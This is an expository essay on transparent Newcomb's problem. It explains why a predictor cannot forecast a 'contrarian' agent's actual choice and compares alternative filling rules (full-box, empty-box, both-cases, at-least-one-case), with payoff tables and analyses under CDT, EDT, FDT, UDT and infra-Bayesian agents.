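# Transparent Newcomb's problem: the incoherent-prediction objection and the rules a predictor can follow

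## The transparent boxes and the agent who defeats every prediction

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent arrives, a predictor forecasts the choice and puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. The agent knows all this and also knows that the predictor is "uncannily good", as Spencer and Wells put it in *Why Take Both Boxes?*.

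Two ordinary principles of choice then conflict. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxers collect $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000. An agent who maximises expected money therefore takes only box B, and would do the same with any predictor more accurate than 50.05%. But the money is already in place, and whatever box B holds, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Philosophers call this second principle dominance. Spencer and Wells reject the dominance principle behind the usual case for two-boxing, but defend two-boxing on other grounds.

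The debate involves three theories of rational choice. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. It two-boxes because neither choice can change what is in box B. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what the act is evidence for. It one-boxes because one-boxing is evidence that box B is full. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, judges an act by what follows if its decision procedure outputs that act. It one-boxes because the prediction depends on the same procedure.

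In the transparent version, the agent can also see into box B and chooses only after looking. An EDT agent who sees the million already knows it is there, so one-boxing can give no further evidence of it. According to the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, this agent two-boxes, like a CDT agent. Agents who follow logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, still one-box when they see that box B is full, according to the same entry.

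### Four policies and one rule

With an opaque box, the agent has the same evidence whether the box is full or empty, so a single choice describes its behaviour. With a transparent box, it can respond differently in each case, so a complete description is a policy that fixes what the agent does if it sees that box B is full and what it does if it sees that box B is empty. Two possible responses in each of two cases make four policies. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists them with their payoffs and calls the two mixed policies "conformist" and "rebel". A plainer name for the rebel is the contrarian.

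| Policy | On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes: $1,000,000 | One-boxes: $0 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | Two-boxes: $1,000 |
| Conformist | One-boxes: $1,000,000 | Two-boxes: $1,000 |
| Contrarian | Two-boxes: $1,001,000 | One-boxes: $0 |

The simplest way to state the transparent problem is to keep the opaque problem's filling rule. Under this unconditional rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will in fact one-box, whatever the agent sees. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states the problem this way in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where a demon puts a million in the right-hand box if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes, and nothing if she has predicted two-boxing. His wording doesn't mention what the participant will be looking at.

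If the predictor is always right, the box can be full only if the agent one-boxes on seeing it full, and empty only if the agent two-boxes on seeing it empty. An agent who always one-boxes must therefore face a full box, and an agent who always two-boxes must face an empty one. The conformist one-boxes on a full box and two-boxes on an empty one, so the prediction is true either way. The contrarian two-boxes on a full box and one-boxes on an empty one, so neither filling makes the prediction true.

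The same count follows from treating each policy as a function from the set {full, empty} to itself. The function takes the filling the agent sees and returns the filling that the agent's response would justify. A true prediction is a fixed point of this function, a filling that it returns unchanged. For each of the two constant policies, the function always returns the same filling, so it has one fixed point. The conformist's function is the identity and has two fixed points, while the contrarian's swaps full and empty and has none.

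So the unconditional rule has two defects. If the predictor is assumed to be right, the rule leads to a contradiction for the contrarian. For the conformist, the rule is consistent but does not determine the outcome, since the agent may leave with $1,000,000 or with $1,000 and the predictor will have been right either way. According to Arbital, the first defect means that no predictor can follow this rule for every possible agent, because some agent could be a contrarian. The argument holds even though contrarians would be odd people, willing to leave $1,000 behind, because the rule is supposed to cover every agent who might face the boxes.

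### The objection on LessWrong

Much of the argument took place in comment threads on LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky and others developed the ideas behind FDT. Gary Drescher's post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (4 February 2010) used transparent boxes to criticise a forerunner of FDT. A commenter replied that part of the trouble lay in the example itself, because if the subject two-boxes on a full box and one-boxes on an empty one, nothing the predictor does can satisfy the conditions. Drescher answered that the version in his book *Good and Real* avoids this because the predictor simulates only the response to a full box. The commenter agreed that this resolved the basic case. The post's description of the forecast now includes the words "if I see $1M", marked as an edit.

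The conformist came up in a discussion of Yudkowsky's manuscript on timeless decision theory. A reader called the policy "tit for tat", after the repeated prisoner's dilemma strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The reader pointed out that either prediction about such an agent will be correct, so the predictor needs some further criterion to decide whether to fill the box. Someone else mistook this for the contrarian's case and replied that the predictor would be wrong whatever it did. The reader explained that the predictor in the example is right every time, and added that any predictor needs at least one self-fulfilling prediction to choose, which is impossible with an agent who always does the opposite of what is predicted.

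In another thread, a commenter imagined a person who doesn't care about the money and wants only to spite the predictor. The commenter concluded that even a predictor that could perfectly simulate this person's brain would have no chance of being right.

### Computing power and the halting problem

With an opaque box, an agent that wants to defy the prediction must first work out what it is. Commenters who defended the standard problem proposed preventing this by giving the predictor far more computing power than the agent. An agent can't hold a simulation of the predictor in memory if the predictor's memory is many times larger than its own. If the agent has a deadline, it will run out of steps before it finishes. The predictor will have simulated the agent up to the deadline, so it will know that the agent reached no answer.

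A transparent box removes this advantage. The contrarian can look at box B, see what was predicted and do the opposite without simulating anything. A two-line program could do this. The predictor may have a copy of that program and can immediately compute that the agent will two-box if box B is full and one-box if it is empty. But the predictor fills box B only if it predicts one-boxing, so its prediction will be wrong whether it fills the box or not, and more computation can't change that.

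One commenter recognised this as the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would ever stop. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program itself, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops forever". The algorithm's answer about this program would always be wrong, so no such algorithm exists. The contrarian likewise takes in a forecast of its own behaviour and does the opposite. An algorithm can still be right about a great many programs, just as the predictor can be right about three of the four policies.

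The comparison with the halting problem is otherwise loose. That problem is unsolvable only because programs may run without limit. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The contrarian acts immediately, and the predictor would still fail if either party had a time limit. The contrarian's act is also decidable, since an onlooker who sees how the predictor has filled the box, and keeps quiet, can forecast it with certainty. The predictor fails because the agent sees its forecast before acting.

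Another commenter made the stronger claim that a predictor who was perfect against every strategy would have to solve the halting problem. That is a fair point about agents who might deliberate forever, but a deadline for choosing solves it. The contrarian is a separate problem, because it can defeat every prediction even with a deadline.

### A limit on accuracy

Agents need not be so consistent. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability p on seeing box B full and with probability r on seeing it empty, and suppose the predictor fills the box with probability f. A full box stands for a forecast of one-boxing, which comes true with probability p. An empty box stands for a forecast of two-boxing, which comes true with probability 1 − r. Overall, then:

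accuracy = fp + (1 − f)(1 − r)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The predictor reaches this maximum by always filling the box if p is larger and never filling it if 1 − r is larger.

For the contrarian, p is 0 and r is 1, so both terms are 0 and the predictor's accuracy is 0 whatever it does. For a near-contrarian with p = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the accuracy is 10%. For an agent who flips a fair coin whatever it sees, it is 50%. The predictor can be right 99% of the time about a particular agent only if that agent one-boxes at least 99% of the time when the box is full, or at most 1% of the time when it is empty.

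The formula assumes that the predictor cannot foresee how the agent's coin will land. If it can, the agent is effectively following one of the four policies each time, and the predictor fails only when that policy is the contrarian one. If the fair-coin agent uses one coin for seeing the box full and another for seeing it empty, it is a contrarian a quarter of the time, and the limit on the predictor's accuracy rises to 75%. The near-contrarian is a contrarian 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so even a predictor who foresees every flip gets only 19% of its forecasts right.

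A LessWrong commenter suggested that when an agent randomises in front of an opaque box, the predictor should fill box B with the same probability as the agent one-boxes. In the transparent version, the agent's probability of one-boxing depends on f, the probability that the box is full. If the agent one-boxes with probability p on seeing a full box and r on seeing an empty one, then f = fp + (1 − f)r, which gives f = r / (1 − p + r). For the contrarian, f is one half, so the predictor fills the box half the time and the agent one-boxes half the time, but every forecast is wrong. For the conformist, the expression is 0/0, which is the second defect in algebraic form.

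### Keeping the unconditional rule

A defender of the rule can accept all this and say that the predictor errs about some agents. This removes the contradiction, since a predictor can fill the box according to its forecast even when the forecast is wrong. Schwarz describes his demon as only "very good at predicting", and he confirmed in a comment below his post that he meant the predictors in his examples to be fallible. Arbital also allows that the next forecast may fail, because otherwise an agent looking at a full box would have to treat two-boxing as visibly impossible.

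Making the predictor fallible removes the contradiction but creates other problems. The predictor is certain to be wrong about a contrarian, whereas people usually treat its errors as equally likely for every agent, which is how they get the figure of $990,000. A contrarian who understands the set-up knows the error is certain, so the predictor's 99% record is irrelevant to its own case. The contrarian's payoff is also undetermined. The contrarian gets $1,001,000 if the predictor wrongly expects one-boxing and nothing if it wrongly expects two-boxing, so nobody can compare this policy with the other three until someone specifies how the predictor errs.

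Perhaps contrarians are rare. If the predictor is right about everyone else, up to 1% of the players can be contrarians before its record falls below 99%. One LessWrong commenter supposed that contrarians make up 10% of the population, and correctly inferred that a predictor with a 99% record must be keeping most of them from playing. But the commenter mistakenly concluded that at most one contrarian in a hundred gets to play, confusing the share of players who are contrarians with the share of contrarians who play. If everybody else plays, the limit is one contrarian in eleven.

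The predictor can keep a good record if contrarians are rare. But the problem is meant to test how an agent should choose, and an agent comparing policies needs to know how it would fare under each, however few other people are contrarians. Conformists, by contrast, may be common. According to one commenter, many firm one-boxers adopt what amounts to the conformist policy when they first meet the transparent version. The predictor's record with them is perfect whether they all get $1 million or all get $1,000.

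Some commenters would have the predictor turn contrarians away, or leave box B empty for them on the principle that trolls get no money. Critics said this forbade the very strategy that exposed the flaw, while the predictor's defenders said the strategy was an attempt to evade the question. The defenders are right on the narrow point of consistency, since a predictor who never plays with contrarians can be correct about everyone it does play with. However, it would have to exclude more than the pure contrarians. If it cannot foresee coin flips, 99% accuracy about each player means turning away everyone with p below 0.99 and r above 0.01, including the fair-coin agent. The conformist can still play, and the outcome is as open as before. Leaving the box empty for contrarians instead abandons the rule, because the contrarian one-boxes on seeing the empty box, so the box's contents no longer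 reflect a true forecast of what the agent does.

Both measures also require the predictor to recognise a contrarian in advance. To do that, it must work out what the agent would do on seeing box B full and on seeing it empty, though the agent will see at most one of these. A predictor that knows both responses does not need to forecast the actual choice. It can decide whether to fill box B based only on how the agent would respond to a full box. Arbital adopts this rule, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it in their paper on FDT.

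## Predicting only what the agent does on seeing a full box

Under the full-box rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box full. In the version Drescher described on LessWrong, the predictor tentatively assumes that the $1,000,000 is there, simulates the agent, and puts real money in the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes the problem from Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* and states the same rule, with the prediction being whether the agent would leave box A behind "upon seeing that both boxes are full".

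The contrarian no longer produces a contradiction. The predictor predicts that this agent would two-box on seeing a full box, so it leaves box B empty. The contrarian sees the empty box, one-boxes and leaves with $0. The prediction is still true, because it was only about what the contrarian would do if the box were full.

The rule also settles the conformist's case. A conformist would one-box on seeing a full box, so the predictor fills it and the conformist gets $1,000,000. Under the unconditional rule, the box's contents and the agent's act each depended on the other. Here the predictor needs to know only how the agent would respond to a full box, and the agent's policy fixes that response before the predictor decides whether to fill the box. The LessWrong reader who had raised the conformist's case accepted this solution, noting that the predictor now runs the agent's procedure on a single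 set of information, as it does when box B is opaque.

### What counts as a correct forecast

Under this rule, a prediction is accurate if it matches what the agent would do on seeing a full box, whether or not the agent ever sees one. An onlooker therefore can't infer from an empty box what the agent will do next. Drescher gave the example of a predictor that leaves the box empty for someone who would have one-boxed on a full one. If that person then two-boxes, the act seems to confirm the forecast, but the forecast was wrong. A correct forecast can also look wrong, as when the contrarian one-boxes on an empty box.

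The predictor's record is hard to check under this rule, because only agents who see a full box show whether the forecast was right. Arbital therefore bases the predictor's success rate on the people who saw a full box, all of whom one-boxed. Some of those who saw an empty box were indignant, and the entry suggests that they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

A predictor can have a perfect record among people who see a full box and still make mistakes about others. Suppose it fills the box for only half of the people who would one-box on seeing it full, and for nobody else. Everyone who sees a full box one-boxes, so its record in the testable cases is perfect, but it has wrongly left the box empty for the other half of the would-be one-boxers. To measure this kind of error, someone would have to overrule the predictor and show full boxes to people it had rejected.

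### The calculation at 99% accuracy

Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent. Let q be the probability that the agent two-boxes on seeing an empty box.

Suppose that the agent's decision procedure outputs one-boxing when it sees a full box. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and leaves the box empty. The agent then gets $1,000 if it two-boxes and nothing otherwise. The expected value is:

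0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Now suppose that the procedure outputs two-boxing on a full box. The agent sees a full box only when the predictor errs, and then takes $1,001,000. The rest of the time it faces an empty box:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00".) An FDT agent will two-box on an empty box, because that gains $1,000 and, under this rule, doesn't affect whether the box is filled. So q is 1, and one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,010, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing on a full box has the higher value whatever q is, so the agent can choose it without knowing how it would respond to an empty box.

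The same two sums give the value of all four policies:

| Policy | q | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 0 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist | 1 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Always two-box | 1 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Contrarian | 0 | $0 | $10,010 |

The conformist does best, but by only $10, which comes from taking box A on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves box B empty. The contrarian gets money only when the predictor makes a mistake. One-boxing on a full box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor's accuracy is above about 50.025%, compared with 50.05% in the opaque problem.

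CDT and EDT agents calculate differently because they start from what they have seen. Given that box B is full, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. The 99% figure does not enter the calculation because they already know the contents. Both would therefore two-box on seeing a full box. The predictor can foresee this, so they usually find the box empty and leave with $1,000.

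An FDT agent uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, its response to a full box, but not to rule out the case in which the box is empty. When it imagines responding differently, it imagines the forecast changing too. So when it considers two-boxing, it imagines a world in which box B is probably empty, even though it sees $1,000,000 there.

Many people find this strange, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the most common view favours two-boxing. In reply, they compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift into the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but is very good at detecting lies. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, just as an agent facing a full box gains nothing by leaving box A. Yet only people who would pay get the lift. Yudkowsky and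 Soares call the two choices precisely equivalent and ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. The comparison fits the full box closely but does not extend to the empty one, because a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing more to decide and so cannot be a contrarian.

They also argue that CDT and EDT agents, if told about the game in advance, would bind themselves to one-box. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, since seeing the contents of box B leads it to the choice that keeps the box empty. Some causal decision theorists agree that binding oneself beforehand can be rational, but think it can also be rational for an agent who isn't bound to two-box later. The full-box rule makes the problem coherent, but it doesn't settle whether the best policy to have adopted determines what to do once the money is visible.

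### Forecasts about a situation that never arises

A predictor who is right 99% of the time occasionally shows a full box to someone who then two-boxes, but a perfect predictor never does. If an agent would two-box on seeing a full box, the perfect predictor's forecast is therefore about an event that cannot happen, and it is unclear what would make that forecast true.

The "if" in the predictor's rule cannot be the "if" of elementary logic, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, "If the agent sees a full box, it one-boxes" is true of anyone who sees an empty box. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty for an agent who always two-boxes. The conditional is then true, so the rule requires a full box. But if the predictor fills the box, the agent two-boxes, so the conditional is false and the rule requires an empty box. The earlier contradiction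 therefore returns, even for an agent who always two-boxes.

Chris Leong discusses this difficulty in his LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using the example of a hitchhiker who never pays. A driver who predicts perfectly would never give this hitchhiker a lift, so asking what the hitchhiker would do in town assumes a contradiction, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

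One repair Leong considers is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up everybody if the number is 1 but otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, it could have been 1, so there is a coherent case in which the non-payer reaches town. His reservation is that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one.

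His own answer distinguishes a situation from an input that describes it. An agent's decision procedure takes observations as input and returns an act. The non-payer's procedure returns "don't pay" for the input "you are in town", even though the non-payer can never be in town. The driver can therefore predict the response to that input without assuming that the situation is possible. Likewise, the predictor can work out what an agent's procedure returns for the input "box B is full".

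Leong later noted that updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT that chooses a complete mapping from inputs to acts, already uses something very similar. Drescher had also described the prediction this way on LessWrong, as what the agent's source code returns when called with the $1,000,000 as its argument. *A Short Note on UDT* mentions that the method explains why an agent never reaches a situation only when the reason lies in the agent's responses to inputs. It does not cover a set-up that admits only agents with particular source code, whatever their responses.

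Thinking of the agent as a program makes this concrete. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* suggests imagining a predictor that can read the agent's source code, which comes close to perfection unless a machine fails or a hacker interferes. The full-box rule then takes three lines:

```
forecast = agent(full)
box = full if forecast is one-box, otherwise empty
act = agent(box)
```

For an agent who always two-boxes, the first line returns two-boxing, the second leaves the box empty and the third returns two-boxing again. The agent leaves with $1,000. The program has run the agent's procedure on the input "full" although no full box ever existed. To follow the unconditional rule, the predictor would instead have to solve this equation:

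```
box = full if agent(box) is one-box, otherwise empty
```

If the predictor has to predict the agent's actual choice, the contents of the box depend on that choice, which in turn depends on the contents. The prediction then requires a fixed point, meaning contents that lead the agent to make the choice that produces them, and the contrarian agent has none. The full-box rule avoids this circularity because it depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so a program can compute the contents without taking them as an input.

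Leong objected to this way of speaking because, although the predictor may show a simulated full box to a simulated agent, that agent is not the one in the room. It has to make the same decisions but could differ in every other respect. A commenter replied with a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing was a consistent outcome, and asked Leong which part of it he disputed. Leong did not dispute the program itself. He said that people usually state the problem as "you see a full box", whereas the program treats it as "you or a simulation of you sees a full box", and that this change needs a justification. The commenter agreed and concluded that they had no real disagreement.

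The program shows that a perfect predictor can follow the full-box rule for all four policies, but Leong's objection concerns the agent's deliberation. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, he points out that an agent who sees the million and knows the predictor is perfect can deduce that it will one-box. Only one act is consistent with what the agent knows, so strictly speaking it has nothing left to decide. The agent can't avoid this conclusion by supposing that it may be the simulation, because the predictor might have made its forecast by general reasoning, without simulating anyone.

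Leong's remedy in that post is to erase the knowledge that the box is full and compare the cases that remain. An agent who one-boxes on seeing a full box finds it full and gets $1,000,000, while an agent who two-boxes whatever it sees finds the box empty and gets $1,000. Leong later decided that "erasing" was a misleading description and preferred to relax the assumption that the agent really sees a full box, so that it also covers an agent whom the predictor only simulates as seeing one. He added that this is the natural assumption to relax because of social convention, not mathematics. As the predictor's accuracy rises towards 100%, the FDT calculation approaches this same comparison.

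### Making the predictor fallible

Arbital's fallible predictor avoids the problem. It has been right in a couple of dozen games rather than a thousand, or is right 99% of the time rather than 99.9%. An agent that two-boxed in front of a full box would conclude that the predictor had made its first mistake, not that the box only looked full.

EDT in particular needs this allowance. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of learning agents, has pointed out that EDT is undefined when the predictor is perfect. To evaluate two-boxing, an EDT agent calculates how much money it should expect given that it sees a full box and two-boxes. This requires dividing by the probability of that combination, which is zero if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor has a small chance of error, the probability is positive and the answer is $1,001,000.

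The allowance also changes what the EDT agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that an EDT agent ignores any act with probability zero. Under that convention, an agent that sees a full box left by a perfect predictor one-boxes, because it has no other act to consider. If the predictor has even one chance in a billion of being wrong, the agent two-boxes. This supports Leong's worry that a nearly perfect predictor is not always a safe substitute for a perfect one.

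### Agents that have to learn

Noise also matters in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning Kosoy helped develop. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of possible probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to an agent that plays the same game repeatedly. The agent considers every policy the predictor might have attributed to it, and excludes from its calculation any that its act contradicts.

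Under the full-box rule, even with a perfect predictor, an agent may be unable to rule out possibilities in which the predictor is wrong about its policy. Suppose a conformist considers the possibility that the predictor has mistaken it for an agent who always two-boxes. Box B would then be empty and the conformist would two-box, just as the predictor expected. The two policies differ only in front of a full box, so the conformist's action can't show that the predictor was wrong. The conformist's worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as for an agent who always two-boxes, and the theory is indifferent between them, even though the conformist gets $1,000,000 in the actual game.

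The full-box rule violates a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly requires that an agent's results not depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. More exactly, the condition fails when every optimal policy has an inferior rival that differs from it only in situations the rival never encounters. The conformist is optimal under the full-box rule, but the agent who always two-boxes does worse and differs from the conformist only on seeing a full box, which the two-boxer never sees. Always one-boxing is also optimal, and the contrarian is its inferior rival for the same reason.

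Adding a little noise restores the condition. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε even for agents who would two-box on seeing it full. A conformist whom the predictor had supposedly taken for a two-boxer would eventually see a full box and one-box, which contradicts that prediction. After n games, the possibility that the predictor took the conformist for a two-boxer has weight (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, the weight falls to 37% after 100 games and below 1% after 500. The conformist policy comes out best given enough games, but in a single game it still only ties with always two-boxing.

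Kosoy argues that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in the version without noise. A learning agent must give up a hypothesis when it observes something the hypothesis rules out. If an agent is certain that it will never see a full box and then sees one, it should doubt its account of the game before it follows a plan made for that game. On this view, pseudocausality is part of what makes a decision problem fair. Leong replied that he expects a learning agent to find a way to solve such problems. Kosoy suspected that a theorem might show this to be impossible, but she also corrected her own claim, saying that in a related theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, pseudocausality is not quite the right test of fairness and an agent that plays the full-box game repeatedly would one-box even without noise.

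## Predicting the response to an empty box, or to both

The full-box rule is one of several that avoid the contradiction. In a LessWrong thread about the contrarian and the conformist, a commenter called the naive version of the transparent problem circular and listed three replacements, including the full-box rule. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing the box empty. Under the both-cases rule, it fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box whether it saw the box full or empty.

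The comment allowed for variations on these rules. An obvious one is the at-least-one-case rule, under which the predictor fills box B unless it predicts that the agent would two-box whether box B is full or empty.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a general reason why such rules are coherent. It represents decision problems as diagrams whose arrows show what depends on what. The diagram contains a loop if the prediction depends on the agent's act, but not if it depends on the agent's policy. A predictor can therefore follow any rule that assigns a filling to each policy.

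Each of the four policies can be assigned a full or an empty box, so there are sixteen such rules. Most, such as filling the box only for agents who always two-box, have little to do with Newcomb's problem. In a recognisable version, the predictor should at least fill the box for an agent who always one-boxes and leave it empty for one who always two-boxes. The predictor can treat the conformist and the contrarian either way, which gives the four rules above.

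### What each policy earns

With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| Policy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both-cases rule | At-least-one-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Contrarian | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

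Under the empty-box rule, the contrarian gets $1,001,000, the largest payoff the game allows. The predictor considers only what the contrarian would do on seeing an empty box. It would one-box, so the predictor fills box B, and the contrarian then sees the million and takes both boxes. Its willingness to one-box when box B is empty costs it no money, because it never sees an empty box. An agent who always one-boxes also gets a full box but gives up $1,000 unnecessarily, since its response to a full box doesn't affect whether the predictor fills box B. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* also finds the contrarian policy optimal in this version.

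The conformist does badly under the empty-box rule for the same reason. It would one-box if it saw a full box, but the predictor considers only its response to an empty box. Because the conformist would two-box in that case, the predictor leaves the box empty, and the conformist takes the $1,000.

Under the both-cases rule, each mixed policy fails one of the predictor's two tests, so both agents find box B empty. The conformist takes box A's $1,000 and the contrarian gets nothing. Always one-boxing is the only policy that earns the million. Under the at-least-one-case rule, each mixed policy passes one test, so both agents find box B full. The contrarian again gets $1,000 more than the agent who always one-boxes.

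### Advice that depends on the rule

MacDermott and colleagues tabulate what several decision theories recommend, and list "one-box" for FDT in the transparent problem. That is correct for the full-box rule, which they adopt. Under the empty-box rule, an FDT agent that sees a full box would take both boxes, because its procedure's response to a full box doesn't affect the prediction. So "one-box in transparent Newcomb" is incomplete advice without the predictor's rule. A CDT agent doesn't need to know the rule, because it takes both boxes whatever it sees. It gets $1,000 under all four rules.

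If the agent knows that the predictor follows one of these rules, but not which one, always one-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and never earns more than $1,000 less than the best policy. The contrarian policy has a higher expected payoff than always one-boxing only if the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the rule is one of the two under which it earns more. The conformist policy never earns more than always one-boxing, and under two of the rules it earns $999,000 less.

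Agents who choose one response at a time face a further complication. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, selects the act for the current observation and estimates the response to any other observation. This causes no problem under the full-box and empty-box rules, because each uses only one response to determine whether the predictor fills the box. Under the other two rules, the value of each response depends on the other.

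Take the at-least-one-case rule, and let q again be the probability that the agent two-boxes on seeing an empty box. One-boxing on a full box is worth $1,000,000 whatever q is. Two-boxing on a full box is worth $1,001,000 if the agent would one-box on an empty box, and $1,000 if it wouldn't:

(1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000q

This exceeds $1,000,000 only if q is below 0.001. To try for the extra $1,000, the agent must be more than 99.9% sure that it would choose to leave with nothing if it saw an empty box.

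Under the both-cases rule, an agent can get stuck two-boxing in both cases, even though one-boxing in both would raise its payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. It can't gain by changing only one response. If it is certain that it would two-box on an empty box, one-boxing on a full box can't get the box filled. If it is certain that it would two-box on a full box, one-boxing on an empty box only loses it $1,000. Any doubt that it would two-box on an empty box is enough to favour one-boxing on a full box. An agent that compares whole policies, as UDT does, avoids the problem.

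The choice of rule also matters to the infra-Bayesian agent, which judges a policy by its worst outcome under the predictions that the agent's acts don't contradict. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* finds that the empty-box version satisfies pseudocausality, a condition that the full-box version fails without noise. Whether the box is full or empty, the contrarian's act contradicts any mistaken prediction about its policy, so it can count on getting $1,001,000. The at-least-one-case rule also satisfies pseudocausality.

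The both-cases rule fails the test. An agent who always one-boxes has to consider that the predictor has mistaken it for a contrarian and left the box empty. The agent would then one-box, as a contrarian would, so its choice would not expose the mistake. Its worst case is $0, compared with $1,000 for an agent who always two-boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent would therefore reject the only policy that earns the million.

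### How many simulations, and in what order

In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, Dawn Drescher (not the Gary Drescher who wrote *Good and Real*) starts from the predictor's procedure instead of its rule. The predictor simulates the agent in front of a full or an empty box B and checks whether the response fits what the agent was shown. The response fits if the agent one-boxes when shown a full box or two-boxes when shown an empty one.

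The most thorough scheme simulates the agent's response to a full box and to an empty one. If the agent makes the same choice in both cases, only one filling matches that choice, and the predictor uses it. Both fillings match the conformist's choices and neither matches the contrarian's, so the predictor needs a default filling for them, chosen in advance. The order of the simulations makes no difference.

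A predictor can save computation by simulating one case and going on to the other only if the response doesn't fit. The order then determines the conformist's payoff. If the predictor starts with a full box, the conformist one-boxes, which fits, so the predictor fills the box and the conformist gets $1,000,000. If it starts with an empty box, the conformist two-boxes, which also fits, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the conformist gets $1,000. The contrarian's response fits in neither case, so the predictor still needs a default for it.

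Running a single simulation takes the least computation and needs no default, but the predictor can no longer tell all the policies apart. If it simulates only a full box, the conformist looks like an agent who always one-boxes, and the contrarian looks like one who always two-boxes. If it simulates only an empty box, these resemblances are reversed.

Once the default is fixed, every one of these schemes is equivalent to one of the four rules:

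| Simulated box | Conformist's box B | Contrarian's box B | Rule if the default is empty | Rule if the default is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and empty | Default | Default | Both-cases | At-least-one-case |
| Full, then empty if needed | Full | Default | Full-box | At-least-one-case |
| Empty, then full if needed | Empty | Default | Both-cases | Empty-box |
| Full only | Full | Empty | Full-box | Full-box |
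| Empty only | Empty | Full | Empty-box | Empty-box |

So a predictor who runs two simulations can end up following the full-box rule, and the number of simulations alone isn't enough to identify the decision problem. The default can matter more than any other part of the procedure. When the predictor simulates both cases, changing the default from empty to full raises the contrarian's payoff from $0 to $1,001,000.

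Dawn Drescher finds an empty box B the more natural default but gives no argument for it. Drescher also proposes a third filling, with nothing in either box, which would let the predictor signal that neither ordinary forecast applies. The predictor could use it for both mixed policies, or only for the contrarian while choosing the conformist's filling at random. The contrarian would get $0, the same as under an empty default, because it takes only box B when it sees that box B is empty. A conformist shown two empty boxes would lose at least $1,000. The proposal also changes the game, because box A no longer always holds $1,000. A LessWrong commenter who considered the same penalty for contrarians decided that leaving box B empty was enough.

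For agents who randomise, the post mentions simulating each case many times to estimate how often they one-box, but it doesn't specify what the predictor should do if an agent one-boxes only most of the time. If a simulation can reproduce the agent's coin flips, the table of payoffs still applies, because the agent follows one of the four policies on each occasion. An agent who flips a separate fair coin for each case would average $250,500 under the both-cases rule and $750,500 under the at-least-one-case rule.

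### Which rule carries over the original problem?

In Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if it "has predicted that you will take only box B". One test of a transparent rule is whether it reduces to this rule when the box is opaque. All four pass, because they differ only over agents whose response depends on the contents, and an agent who can't see inside responds the same way whatever the box holds. The commenter who listed the conditional rules pointed out that a predictor could also use them in the opaque problem, where they would handle anyone who brought an X-ray imager or kitchen scales to check the contents.

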